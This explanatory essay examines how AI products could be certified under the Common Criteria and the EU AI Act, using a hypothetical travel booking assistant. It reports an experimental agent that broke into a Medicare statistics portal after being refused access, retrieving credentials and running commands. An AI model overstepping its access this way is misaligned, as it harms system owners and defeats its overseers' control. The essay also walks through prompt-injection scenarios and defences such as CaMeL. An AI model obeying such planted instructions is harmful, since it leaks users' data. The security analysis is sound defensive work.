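Evaluators can test the functions to a useful extent by comparing search results with the database and checking the answers to several hundred baggage questions against the company's written rules. They cannot establish that the assistant will answer correctly when a customer words a question in a way the evaluators did not try.

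Whether evaluators can test the rule about who owns a booking depends on the design. In a good design, the database takes the customer's identity from the login and checks every call itself. The evaluators create two customers and send calls to the database without involving the model. Testing three operations on the customer's own booking and on the other customer's gives six basic cases. The evaluators also test the login and try to get around the check, but they do not need to try every sentence a customer might type, because the database does not release the other customer's booking whatever the model produces.

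In a bad design, the model can read every booking, and the company relies on an instruction to keep it from revealing other customers' bookings. The requirement is the same, but the evaluators now have to find out whether any phrasing can make the model ignore that instruction.

Even the good design allows some mistakes. If a customer with two bookings asks the assistant to cancel the one in May, it may cancel the one in June instead. The database allows this because both bookings belong to the customer, much as an operating system lets a virus delete the files of the user who runs it. The company could add a confirmation button outside the model. Evaluators could test the button, but not whether customers read what they are confirming.

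The requirement to refuse requests unrelated to travel is much harder to test. The standard's catalogue provides wording for access control requirements but none for limiting the subject of a conversation, so the company would have to write its own. It would first have to define travel. A question about vaccinations for Kenya presumably counts as travel. A request for a program that compares air fares is more doubtful, and a user who gets that program can then ask for changes unrelated to fares.

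Even if the company manages to write a precise definition, it cannot test every meaningful message. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, different messages of twenty words, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, the rest are too many to check. Refusals are also difficult to test because, as Patel notes, a product passes only if it refuses for the right reason. A router that rejects a faulty certificate with an unrelated error has not passed. If the assistant refuses a request because it contains one suspicious word, a user may succeed by choosing another word, and a tester could not tell this from a record of the refusal.

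The company could easily avoid this problem by deleting the requirement and relying on the assumption that customers use the assistant only for travel. The evaluators could object that this assumption is unrealistic for a public website, but if they accepted it, they would not have to test requests about anything else. The company could then obtain a certificate without changing the product, and visitors could still use the assistant to write malicious software or fraudulent letters.

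The assumption about the supplier causes a timing problem. The certificate applies to one version of a model, and changing the parameters creates a new version. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the company depends on the supplier to tell it which version is answering its customers. Even if a contract requires notice of changes, the laboratory's findings don't cover a model it never examined.

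### Target, scope and reproducibility

Wang and colleagues explain the same difficulty by comparing general-purpose AI with AI that developers build for one task. Take a system that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. Its developers train it on past loans whose outcomes they know, and set some of those loans aside. They then run the system on the loans they set aside and count how often it is right. According to the paper, such an evaluation has three useful properties:

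| Property | AI for one task | General-purpose AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear target | Evaluators measure the task for which developers trained the system | Training has no particular task as its aim, so evaluators choose broad abilities such as reasoning |
| Proper scope | Evaluators can define the possible inputs and the intended uses | The inputs are open-ended and the uses vary with each application |
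| Reproducibility | Different evaluators with the same inputs, outputs and measures can confirm the result | Results vary with instructions, fine-tuning and other adaptations |

Evaluators of general-purpose models usually rely on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, often multiple-choice. A benchmark for reasoning is supposed to indicate how well a model will do at the many tasks that require reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the connection between abilities like this and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous", partly because the questions seldom resemble what people use the models for.

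The lack of a clear target and a proper scope matters most for certification, because a laboratory needs something to judge a product against and needs to know what the product will face. The point about reproducibility is weaker. It rests mainly on how much small changes in instructions or fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour. Certifiers have long dealt with products whose behaviour depends on their settings by fixing an evaluated configuration. A laboratory could likewise record the model version, instructions and tools, and another laboratory could repeat the tests with the same ones. The results would apply only to that configuration, as they do for a router.

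Unlike the bare model, the travel company's assistant has a target, because the company has said what the assistant is for, and a configuration that the company can hold steady for a while. But having a purpose does not by itself limit the assistant's scope. Evaluators of the loan system know that it will receive only loan applications, because it cannot accept anything else, whereas the booking assistant has a text box into which users can type anything.

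Wang and colleagues also object that testing a model in isolation leaves out the users, organisation and implementation decisions that determine whether harm occurs. They criticise S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill, on these grounds. It would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The objection is convincing for a harm such as hiring discrimination, which depends on how an employer uses the model, but less so for an ability such as hacking into computers, which is dangerous in many settings. So although the paper recommends that regulators generally focus on applications, testing the model itself can still be useful.

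### Random output

Another objection is that large language models (LLMs) are not deterministic. *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), the summary of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome, describes the standard as based on the principle that a given input produces a predictable, repeatable output. An LLM may answer the same question differently each time. The presenters say this is a challenge to the requirements on both design documents and testing, and makes traditional methods difficult or even impossible to apply.

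The operator can remove most of the randomness. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the surrounding program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The operator can tell the program to always take the most probable one instead, though small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic may still occasionally alter an answer. This doesn't help the evaluators much. They would know that the assistant always gives the same answer to a question they have tried, but nothing definite about how it answers other questions.

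The standard also allows random output. Routers need random numbers to make encryption keys, and Patel describes how evaluators assess the source. The vendor has to explain the physical origin of the randomness, and somebody has to estimate how unpredictable the raw output is from a large quantity of it. An evaluation needs a verdict that another evaluator would also reach. The summary of another talk at the conference, ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria* (2026), refers to the framework's high demands on reproducibility. Two laboratories can get different individual answers from a model and still agree on how often it fails.

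The travel company could therefore replace "shall refuse" with a maximum failure rate. Suppose the assistant wrongly complies with a share *p* of unrelated requests. If evaluators draw *n* requests independently and at random, the probability that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, they could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.1%. The presenters in Rome propose something similar for the long term, with additional packages of requirements that profiles could use to set limits on probabilistic outputs.

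A statistical test of this kind answers the objection about determinism but leaves several problems unsolved:

- The result holds only for requests like those in the sample. An attacker does not pick requests at random, but looks for the ones that work. The source of a router's random numbers is easier to assess in this respect, because in normal operation nobody is choosing words to make it fail.
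- A low rate can still be too high. If a particular forbidden request succeeds once in a thousand attempts, somebody who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.
- Somebody has to decide which answers count as failures. A traffic capture shows whether a router accepted a cipher suite, but two graders may disagree about whether a vague answer has helped a fraudster.
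- The profile's authors have to choose an acceptable rate, and a rate that is tolerable for off-topic recipes may be intolerable for instructions that could kill people.

The *International AI Safety Report* described existing evaluations of general-purpose AI as mainly "spot checks" and warned that test conditions differ from the real world. Evaluators can use statistics to make a spot check more precise, but not to identify the requests they failed to imagine.

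### Protecting assets and preventing harm to others

People discussing AI certification often merge two questions. One is whether a system protects what people entrust to it, such as customers' bookings. The other is whether the system can harm other people, either because someone uses it to do so or through its own actions.

The Common Criteria address the question about protection, as the operating system profiles did. The booking assistant's ownership rule is also about protection, and evaluators can test it well if the assistant is well designed. The rule against unrelated requests is partly about harm to others, since it would stop someone from using the assistant to write a fraudulent letter. It also saves the company the cost of answering those requests. An assistant could protect bookings perfectly without refusing to help with fraud, or the reverse.

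An incident in June 2026 illustrates how a system can do harm when nobody intends to misuse it. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had given an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The model was working as an agent, using tools to carry out the task in several steps. According to the company's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had difficulty finding the figures and gained unauthorised access to non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anybody's medical records.

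Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had first refused the agent access to certain information. The government did not learn of the breach until September. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

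The portal failed to protect what the Australian government had entrusted to it, and a security evaluation of the portal might have found the weakness. An evaluation of how well the agent protected OpenAI's own data would not have addressed the break-in. Assuming cooperative users would not have helped either, because the assumption would have been true: the task was harmless and OpenAI did not ask the model to break in. The intended function was also harmless, since OpenAI says it trains models on such tasks so that they can find, interpret and analyse publicly available information, but breaking into the portal was a reachable capability even though nobody had asked for it.

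The case shows that well-behaved users and a list of declared functions are not enough to establish that an agent is harmless. It does not prove that a laboratory would have missed the danger, because the model was for internal use and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and nobody had presented it as certified.

A vendor could add a requirement that its agent shall not access any computer without authorisation. Evaluators could build a practice network and see whether the agent breaks in, but they would be testing only a sample of situations, just as they test only a sample of requests. They would also need to know what counts as authorised. In another of the cases that OpenAI disclosed, agents found an exposed access key to a Victorian health agency's reporting system and used it to retrieve aggregate statistics. According to IT-Online, OpenAI said it was unclear how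 far the information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's access policies. Even with a complete record of the agents' actions, an evaluator might not be able to decide whether the access was authorised.

OpenAI responded by blocking live internet access in these research environments, and it now supplies web pages from stored copies. A claim that the block works is easier to check, because a laboratory could try to connect to outside addresses from within the environment, much as it tests a firewall. It would not need to know what question the model was working on or what the model might attempt. So the method can cover some harm to others, but only harm that has to pass through a channel controlled by something outside the model.

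A company cannot use that solution if its agent has to make purchases or fill in forms on live websites. The solution also doesn't prevent harm that a user carries out after reading an answer. If the booking assistant writes a persuasive fraudulent letter, the letter only has to pass through the same channel that carries the flight times.

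## The case for certifying the protections around the model

The fraudulent letter is a problem for anyone who wants to certify what a model can do. People who work with the Common Criteria often propose certifying instead that a product protects what its users and owner have entrusted to it, however the model inside it behaves. The vendor then needs a list of assets, such as bookings, passwords and money, rather than a list of the model's functions. It also needs ordinary software between those assets and the model, which evaluators can test.

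This approach assumes the worst about the model, with good reason. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them. According to The Decoder, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warns that even leading AI providers struggle to defend against such attacks, and that there is "no single bullet proof solution". *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025), by the office and its French counterpart, ANSSI, therefore advises operators to limit what a system built on a language model may access and to keep critical decisions under human supervision.

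### The booking assistant with a new boundary

The travel company's first Security Target required the assistant to refuse requests unrelated to travel, a requirement no laboratory could test thoroughly. Under the new plan, the company deletes that requirement and assumes that an attacker might be choosing the model's words at any moment. It puts a gateway, a conventional program with fixed rules, between the model and everything of value. The gateway accepts only a few kinds of request from the model, such as searching for a flight or cancelling a booking, and checks each one before carrying it out.

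| Asset | Protection in ordinary code | What evaluators try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other customers' bookings | The gateway takes the customer's identity from the login, never from the model | Requesting somebody else's booking |
| The customer's own bookings | The website shows a confirmation button that the model cannot press | Cancelling without a confirmation |
| The database password | The gateway keeps it and never passes it to the model | Searching everything the gateway sends to the model |
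| The company's money | The gateway refunds only the price paid, to the card that paid it | Requesting a larger refund, or one to another card |

As with the ownership check in the first draft, the evaluators can leave the model out. They connect their own program in its place and send the gateway the most hostile requests they can devise. If the gateway withstands them, it matters little what a customer typed or which model the company uses. The supplier could update the model without invalidating the laboratory's findings about the gateway, although a scheme might still review the change if the model is part of the certified product.

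The company also deletes the assumption that customers use the assistant only for travel, because the protection of the bookings no longer depends on it. In the first draft, this assumption let the company avoid a difficult test.

The gateway cannot protect information that the model already has. If the company had trained the model on booking records, or let it remember earlier conversations, the model could repeat one customer's details to another without making any request. The company therefore has to give the model only the current customer's data and start each conversation afresh. The supplier runs the model on its own servers and can read the conversations, so the company must also either assume that the supplier keeps them confidential or bring those servers inside the evaluation boundary.

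### Proposals at the 2026 conference

The 2025 programme of the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC 2025) had one session devoted to AI. The 2026 programme, for the conference in Rome, listed talks about AI on all three days. Three of these talks propose extending the existing method to products that contain AI. Their one-paragraph abstracts describe the general approach but do not give the wording of any requirement or the result of a trial evaluation.

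Seth Nielson, who heads the American firm Crimson Vista, wants Protection Profiles eventually to set limits on probabilistic outputs. He also proposed a pathway for immediate use, which, as ICCC summarises it, is close to the gateway design. The Common Criteria distinguish the parts of a product that enforce its security requirements from the parts that do not. Nielson treats the language model as a part that does not enforce them and isolates it behind deterministic "mediators". The vendor would then seek an EAL2 certificate under the present rules.

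Nielson intends the mediators to satisfy two kinds of assurance requirement. For the security architecture, the vendor has to explain why untrusted parts of the product can't tamper with the enforcing parts or bypass them. For the vulnerability analysis, evaluators look for ways to tamper with or bypass the enforcing parts. This proposal applies the idea behind the access checks in Windows 2000, treating the model as an untrusted program. It is the most concrete of the three proposals and needs no change to the standard. However, EAL2 is a modest level, and the vendor would have to show that its mediators control every route from the model to the assets.

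CLR Labs, a French testing laboratory, has developed a modular Protection Profile for systems based on machine learning. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026) contrasts this profile with evaluations that concentrate on exploiting the model itself. It proposes vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing focused on AI-specific assets, which it takes from a draft European standard, prEN 18282.

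The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote the draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) to support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. It was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). The draft covers attackers who manipulate training data, tamper with pre-trained components, craft inputs that cause mistakes, extract confidential information or exploit flaws in a model. For most of these attacks, it has separate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. A binding annex lists the AI-specific assets.

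These assets differ somewhat from the ones the travel company's customers care about. CEN-CENELEC counts the theft of information about training data, model parameters and a system's embedded instructions as a confidentiality attack. Much of this information belongs to the developer. The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity, so the booking database would need additional requirements. A vendor could reasonably want both Nielson's mediators, which protect assets from the model, and a profile based on prEN 18282, which mainly protects the model and its data from outsiders.

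The least specific proposal comes from a working group that ANSSI set up in 2025 with French evaluation laboratories and other organisations. According to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), the group has produced methods that are not tied to particular uses or evaluation levels. They are based on the Common Criteria, with some extensions, and the group wants international approval for them. Because ANSSI also runs the French certification scheme, these methods may have a better chance of adoption than a single laboratory's profile.

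### How evaluators score an attack

No gateway can resist an attacker with unlimited time and money. The vendor therefore chooses how strong an attacker the product should withstand, and the evaluators measure each attack they find against that choice. The measure is attack potential, which Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) calculates by adding points for five factors. (The method, like the criteria, has a newer edition, ISO/IEC's *Requirements and methodology for IT security evaluation* (2026), that schemes have yet to adopt.)

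| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a fortnight 2; a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is impossible |
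| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person is familiar with the security of that type of product, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and how to devise new attacks. Restricted knowledge is what a developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical knowledge is limited to a few individuals. The window of opportunity counts as easy if the attacker needs access for less than a day, moderate if they need it for less than a month and difficult if they need it for longer. For hardware, it also depends on how many samples the attacker needs. Standard equipment includes anything easy to download. Specialised equipment takes some effort to buy or build, and bespoke equipment is specially made, very expensive or under controlled distribution.

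The total score falls into one of five bands. The method has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and each requires the product to withstand attacks up to a certain score.

| Total points | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
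| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

A low score means the attack takes little effort, and a product fails if even one successful attack scores too low for the chosen level. If a vendor aims for level 5 and an attack worth 21 points defeats a security requirement, the product fails. At EAL2, which includes level 2, a product can pass despite a known weakness if exploiting it scores at least 10 points. The evaluators record the weakness in their technical report as a residual vulnerability.

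Common Criteria works through an example in which users log in with a number of four to six different digits. In the worst case, the user chooses four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities once consecutive sequences are excluded. The system allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs 42 hours on average. A layman with standard equipment can do this, and the attack scores 1 point. (The text calls this too low even for Basic, although the table starts Basic at 0.)

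The method gives no points for an attacker's motivation, because nobody can measure it well, but vendors should consider it when they choose a level. The point values are "not mathematically proven", and schemes may adjust them for a technology. Two other cautions in the CEM matter for AI. Several weaknesses that are each rated hard to exploit may together allow an easier attack. The basic calculation also ignores whether an attack relies on unlikely chance events, though evaluators may cite that reliance to justify a different rating. This makes an injection that rarely works hard to rate, because an attacker may be able to automate the attempts.

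### Malicious text in a hotel description

Suppose the booking assistant answers questions about hotels by retrieving descriptions that the hotels write themselves. An attacker registers as a hotel and writes a description that contains instructions to the model. When a customer asks about the hotel, the model reads the description and, as instructed, tries to e-mail the customer's travel details to the attacker.

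In a version without the gateway, the model can send e-mail to any address, and the attack succeeds. A plausible score would be:

- **Elapsed time:** several days, 1 point.
- **Expertise:** proficient, 3 points.
- **Knowledge:** public, 0 points, since anyone can open a customer account and study the answers.
- **Window of opportunity:** moderate, 4 points, because the description has to stay online for some days without the company noticing.
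- **Equipment:** standard, 0 points.

The total of 8 is in the Basic band, so the product fails at every level. Another laboratory might treat the attacker's access as unlimited and give a total of 4, with the same result.

With the gateway, the same text may still mislead the model. But the gateway sends e-mail only to the address in the customer's account, so the attack fails and is not scored. The attacker now has to find a flaw in the gateway. If this takes an expert two months and requires restricted design documents, with the other factors unchanged, the score is 7 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 20, or High, and the product could pass at level 4.

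Such a score can fall without any change to the gateway, because it depends on what help attackers can get. According to Common Criteria, equipment or software can partly replace time and expertise, and freely available tools may let people with little skill carry out sophisticated attacks. An AI system that finds flaws in software is a tool of this kind. If it lets a proficient person find the gateway's flaw within a week, the points for time fall from 7 to 1 and the points for expertise from 6 to 3. The total is then 11, which is rated Enhanced-Basic, and the product would pass only at levels 1 and 2.

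The evaluators would also have to classify the AI system itself. A system that anybody can use is presumably standard equipment and adds no points. If the developer supplied it only to selected customers, the evaluators might classify it as specialised and add 4 points, for a total of 15. That classification could be out of date within months, but a certificate can last for five years.

### An attack table for deep learning

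A working group is preparing an international standard, ISO/IEC 25959, to adapt this scoring to deep learning, the technique behind language models and modern image recognition. Work began on 18 September 2025 and the text is a working draft, according to DIN's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*.

*Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, the proposal available from BSI, the British standards body, starts with the difficulty of searching published research for weaknesses that might affect a product, which evaluators have to do. Between 2022 and 2024, about 2,750 papers had "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. A laboratory with a few months for an evaluation can't go through them all. It could skip attacks too difficult for the assumed attacker, but the general table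 doesn't show how to rate an attack on a deep learning model.

The new table would express the five factors in terms that researchers in the field already use. These include whether the attacker can see inside the model or only query it, how many queries and how much computing time the attack needs, and whether a person would notice the altered input. BSI gives three examples:

- For image recognition in uncritical personal use, evaluators would consider attackers who know little about the product and can't train models of their own.
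- For an automated shop checkout, they would test physical tricks such as a sticker that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one.
- For a self-driving car, they would assume that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and defences.

The proposal covers image recognition first, though others may use the table elsewhere. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) describes eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States, who are still developing realistic attack scenarios. By autumn 2026, they were also looking at language models and agents. They may later start a separate project to test their scores on a model product. Until then, a laboratory rating the attack on the booking assistant has to rely largely on its own judgement.

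### Enforcing policy around an agent

The booking gateway works because the company can list the few operations that the assistant needs. An agent that reads documents, queries databases and sends messages in an order that depends on the task needs more flexible control. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is one of the best-known designs for this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on more recent models and extended it to several agents that work together.

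CaMeL splits the agent's work between two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the contents of an e-mail or web page. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to use and in what order. A quarantined model with no access to tools processes the untrusted material, for example by summarising it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can check a policy before every use of a tool.

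Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a hotel's description and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model writes the steps before anything opens the description. If the description contains an instruction to e-mail an outsider, it may fool the quarantined model, but that model cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes but can't create a new one. The policies guard against a permitted step carrying the wrong data, such as a private file sent to someone who has no right to see it.

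The guarantee doesn't extend automatically to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They planted an instruction in the database to e-mail the information to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and added the extra e-mail to its plan. A buyer could therefore combine three agents that had each passed an evaluation and still have an insecure system.

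Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with five models and 949 attacks per configuration, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, results varied widely between models, and the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not prove GPT-5.5 immune, since stronger attacks that adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model tested.

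Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. The success rate falls partly because the planning model must write the whole program before seeing any results, so it cannot adjust when a tool returns something unexpected. The experiments did not include data policies, which might have blocked more tasks.

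The structure is more useful to a laboratory than the 0.0%, because a count of failed attacks covers only the attacks somebody tried. Evaluators can inspect the interpreter and test whether untrusted data ever gets into an instruction, without needing to know what the data contains. But they would have to evaluate the actual implementation, and other implementations have done less well. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two such controls, one modelled on CaMeL, to agents that type commands directly into a computer. It found no measurable security gain from either, but limits that result to those adaptations.

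*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies check each use of a tool separately, based on the tool, its inputs and where those inputs came from. A rule about a sequence of actions, such as allowing no more than three cancellations in a day, requires keeping track of earlier steps. The travel company could enforce that rule in its database, but a vendor relying on CaMeL's policies alone would have to extend them.

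### Harmful answers

All these designs control what a model can reach and do much more than what it writes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system similar to CaMeL. The system's policies stopped every forbidden flow of information in a standard set of tests, but its guarantee does not cover attacks that only change the text of an answer. A hotel could still plant a sentence that makes the booking assistant describe a rival as closed for repairs. The customer would then get false advice, even though no data left the system and no tool did anything forbidden.

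The protections are even less relevant when the user wants the harmful text, such as the fraudulent letter. The gateway has nothing to check, and the laboratory could award the highest level of vulnerability analysis to an assistant that routinely writes such letters.

A vendor could try to cover harmful text by listing the assistant's intended use as an asset. CEN-CENELEC offers some support for this, because its definition of an attack includes any crafted input that contains instructions to make a system behave contrary to its intended use. A customer's prompt that gets the booking assistant to write malicious software arguably fits that definition. But the vendor would then need a requirement about what the model may write, and the evaluators would again have to test refusals, or filters that have to recognise harmful text.

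Defenders of the approach can point out that operating system certificates never covered blackmail letters either, but an operating system contributes little to blackmail beyond storing and printing the letter. A language model can write it, or supply technical knowledge that the user lacks. A buyer who worries only about the company's data can accept the omission, but it is not acceptable to somebody who has to decide whether the public should have access to the model.

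Buyers may also overlook the omission. In March 2025, the firewall maker Clavister (2025) announced that its latest "AI-powered" software had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 with additions. In June it clarified that the AI functions were not part of the Security Target.

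## The case for certifying each application for its intended purpose

Supporters of another approach think that nobody should certify a general-purpose model at all, and that assessors should instead examine each system built on one for its stated use. They would assess a bank's loan adviser and a hospital's triage tool separately, each for its own purpose, even if both ran on the same model. With the travel company's assistant, they would start by asking whether it is any good at booking travel, a question that evaluators can skip when they test only the gateway.

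### Regulating uses and consequences

Wang and colleagues make the general argument, though about regulation. AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat raises similar concerns in each case, so legislators can write common rules for it. A general-purpose model can help with these decisions too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and fix programs, which raise concerns with little in common: unsuitable content, clients' secrets and insecure code. A rule for the model itself has to leave out the details that make each use risky, so regulators are left with technical properties, such as the amount of computing used in training, that are easy to measure but often a poor guide to harm.

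Rules based on technical features also encourage evasion. The paper gives the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targets one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. A threshold for training compute could similarly exempt a small model that spreads misinformation while covering a large one that simulates the climate.

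Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators generally target applications and their consequences. They would allow technical rules as a last resort, on three conditions: rules about use are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. They discuss three candidates for such rules. Help with biological weapons could cause a catastrophe before any court could act. Anyone can make sexual deepfakes of real people immediately, cheaply and in large numbers, so legislators might require image generators to filter them out. Some state and local governments have already banned the use of facial recognition.

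With these exceptions, the recommendation allows model-level rules on the capabilities that sceptics of product certification fear most, so it conflicts with model testing much less than it first appears to.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, applies much of this idea. Its most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops or commissions a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The Act also defines a system's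 performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of both use for the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

Suppose the travel company builds a second product on the same model, a tool that ranks job applications for its call centre. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use but not flight booking, so the company has far more duties for the ranking tool than for the booking assistant.

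A manager might later use the tool to decide which employees to dismiss, which the company did not intend but could easily have foreseen. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the company could have excluded this use by assuming it would not happen. The AI Act does not let a provider exclude predictable misuse this way, though lawyers can argue about what is "reasonably foreseeable".

A provider might also try to avoid the rules by stating no particular purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent this. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose would include those uses. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service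 is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it.

DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, sets out the contrary argument that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose by choosing how to use it. The Commission's reading fits the Act better, since the Act defines intended purpose only by what the provider intends. That reading could also make many general chatbots high-risk, because they can all sort job applications and their makers seldom advertise them for one task. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

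### How a provider assesses a high-risk system

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, for which certain EU product laws require assessment by an outside body. Or its intended purpose may be on the list in Annex III of the Act, as recruitment is. In either case, the provider has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. For the ranking tool, this could involve the following:

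| Article | Subject | What the travel company might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Risk management | Assess the risks of ranking applicants, and of using the ranks to dismiss staff |
| 10 | Data | Check whether its test applications include enough older people |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the tool and the model it runs on |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Log every ranking automatically |
| 13 | Transparency | Tell recruiters how accurate the tool is and when it tends to fail |
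| 14 | Human oversight | Let recruiters overrule a ranking |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measure errors and try to manipulate the rankings |

Under Article 9, the company has to test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it chose beforehand to suit the intended purpose. It could compare the tool's rankings of 2,000 past applications with those of experienced recruiters, and check whether the tool marks down older applicants. The model's developer could not run these tests, because it does not know the job, the applicants or how recruiters will use the rankings. A stated purpose gives evaluators much of what they lack with a general-purpose model, including a clear target to test against.

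The provider then has to show that it has met the requirements, through a process called conformity assessment. For every category in Annex III except biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, in which the provider assesses itself. VDE, a German engineering association, lists the provider's tasks as checking the system and its documents, verifying that the system meets all the requirements, keeping the documentation complete and managing quality throughout the system's life. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

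No independent laboratory ever has to examine the ranking tool, whereas the EUCC does not let vendors certify their own products. Supporters of certification by purpose can therefore cite the AI Act for its definitions and method of classification, but less easily as an example of certification.

Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, may need outside assessment under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to support the Act, may choose between internal control and a notified body, an assessor that a government has designated. If no such standards exist and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, the provider must use a notified body.

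A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The provider can therefore plan some updates in advance and make them without repeating the assessment, which suits AI models better than a certificate for one exact version.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product laws. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until the provider significantly changes their design, but those intended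 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### What a security certificate counts for

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, output or performance. For example, an applicant might hide white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank them first. The draft standard prEN 18282 supports this requirement.

A Common Criteria certificate can help a provider meet the requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 42*, the law presumes that a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme, such as the EUCC, satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 to the extent that the certificate covers it. If the travel company had an EUCC certificate for the database that stores applications, the certificate could support the claim that outsiders cannot read them. It would not be evidence that the tool withstands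 hidden instructions unless the Security Target included a requirement about them, and it would not count towards accuracy, fairness or human oversight.

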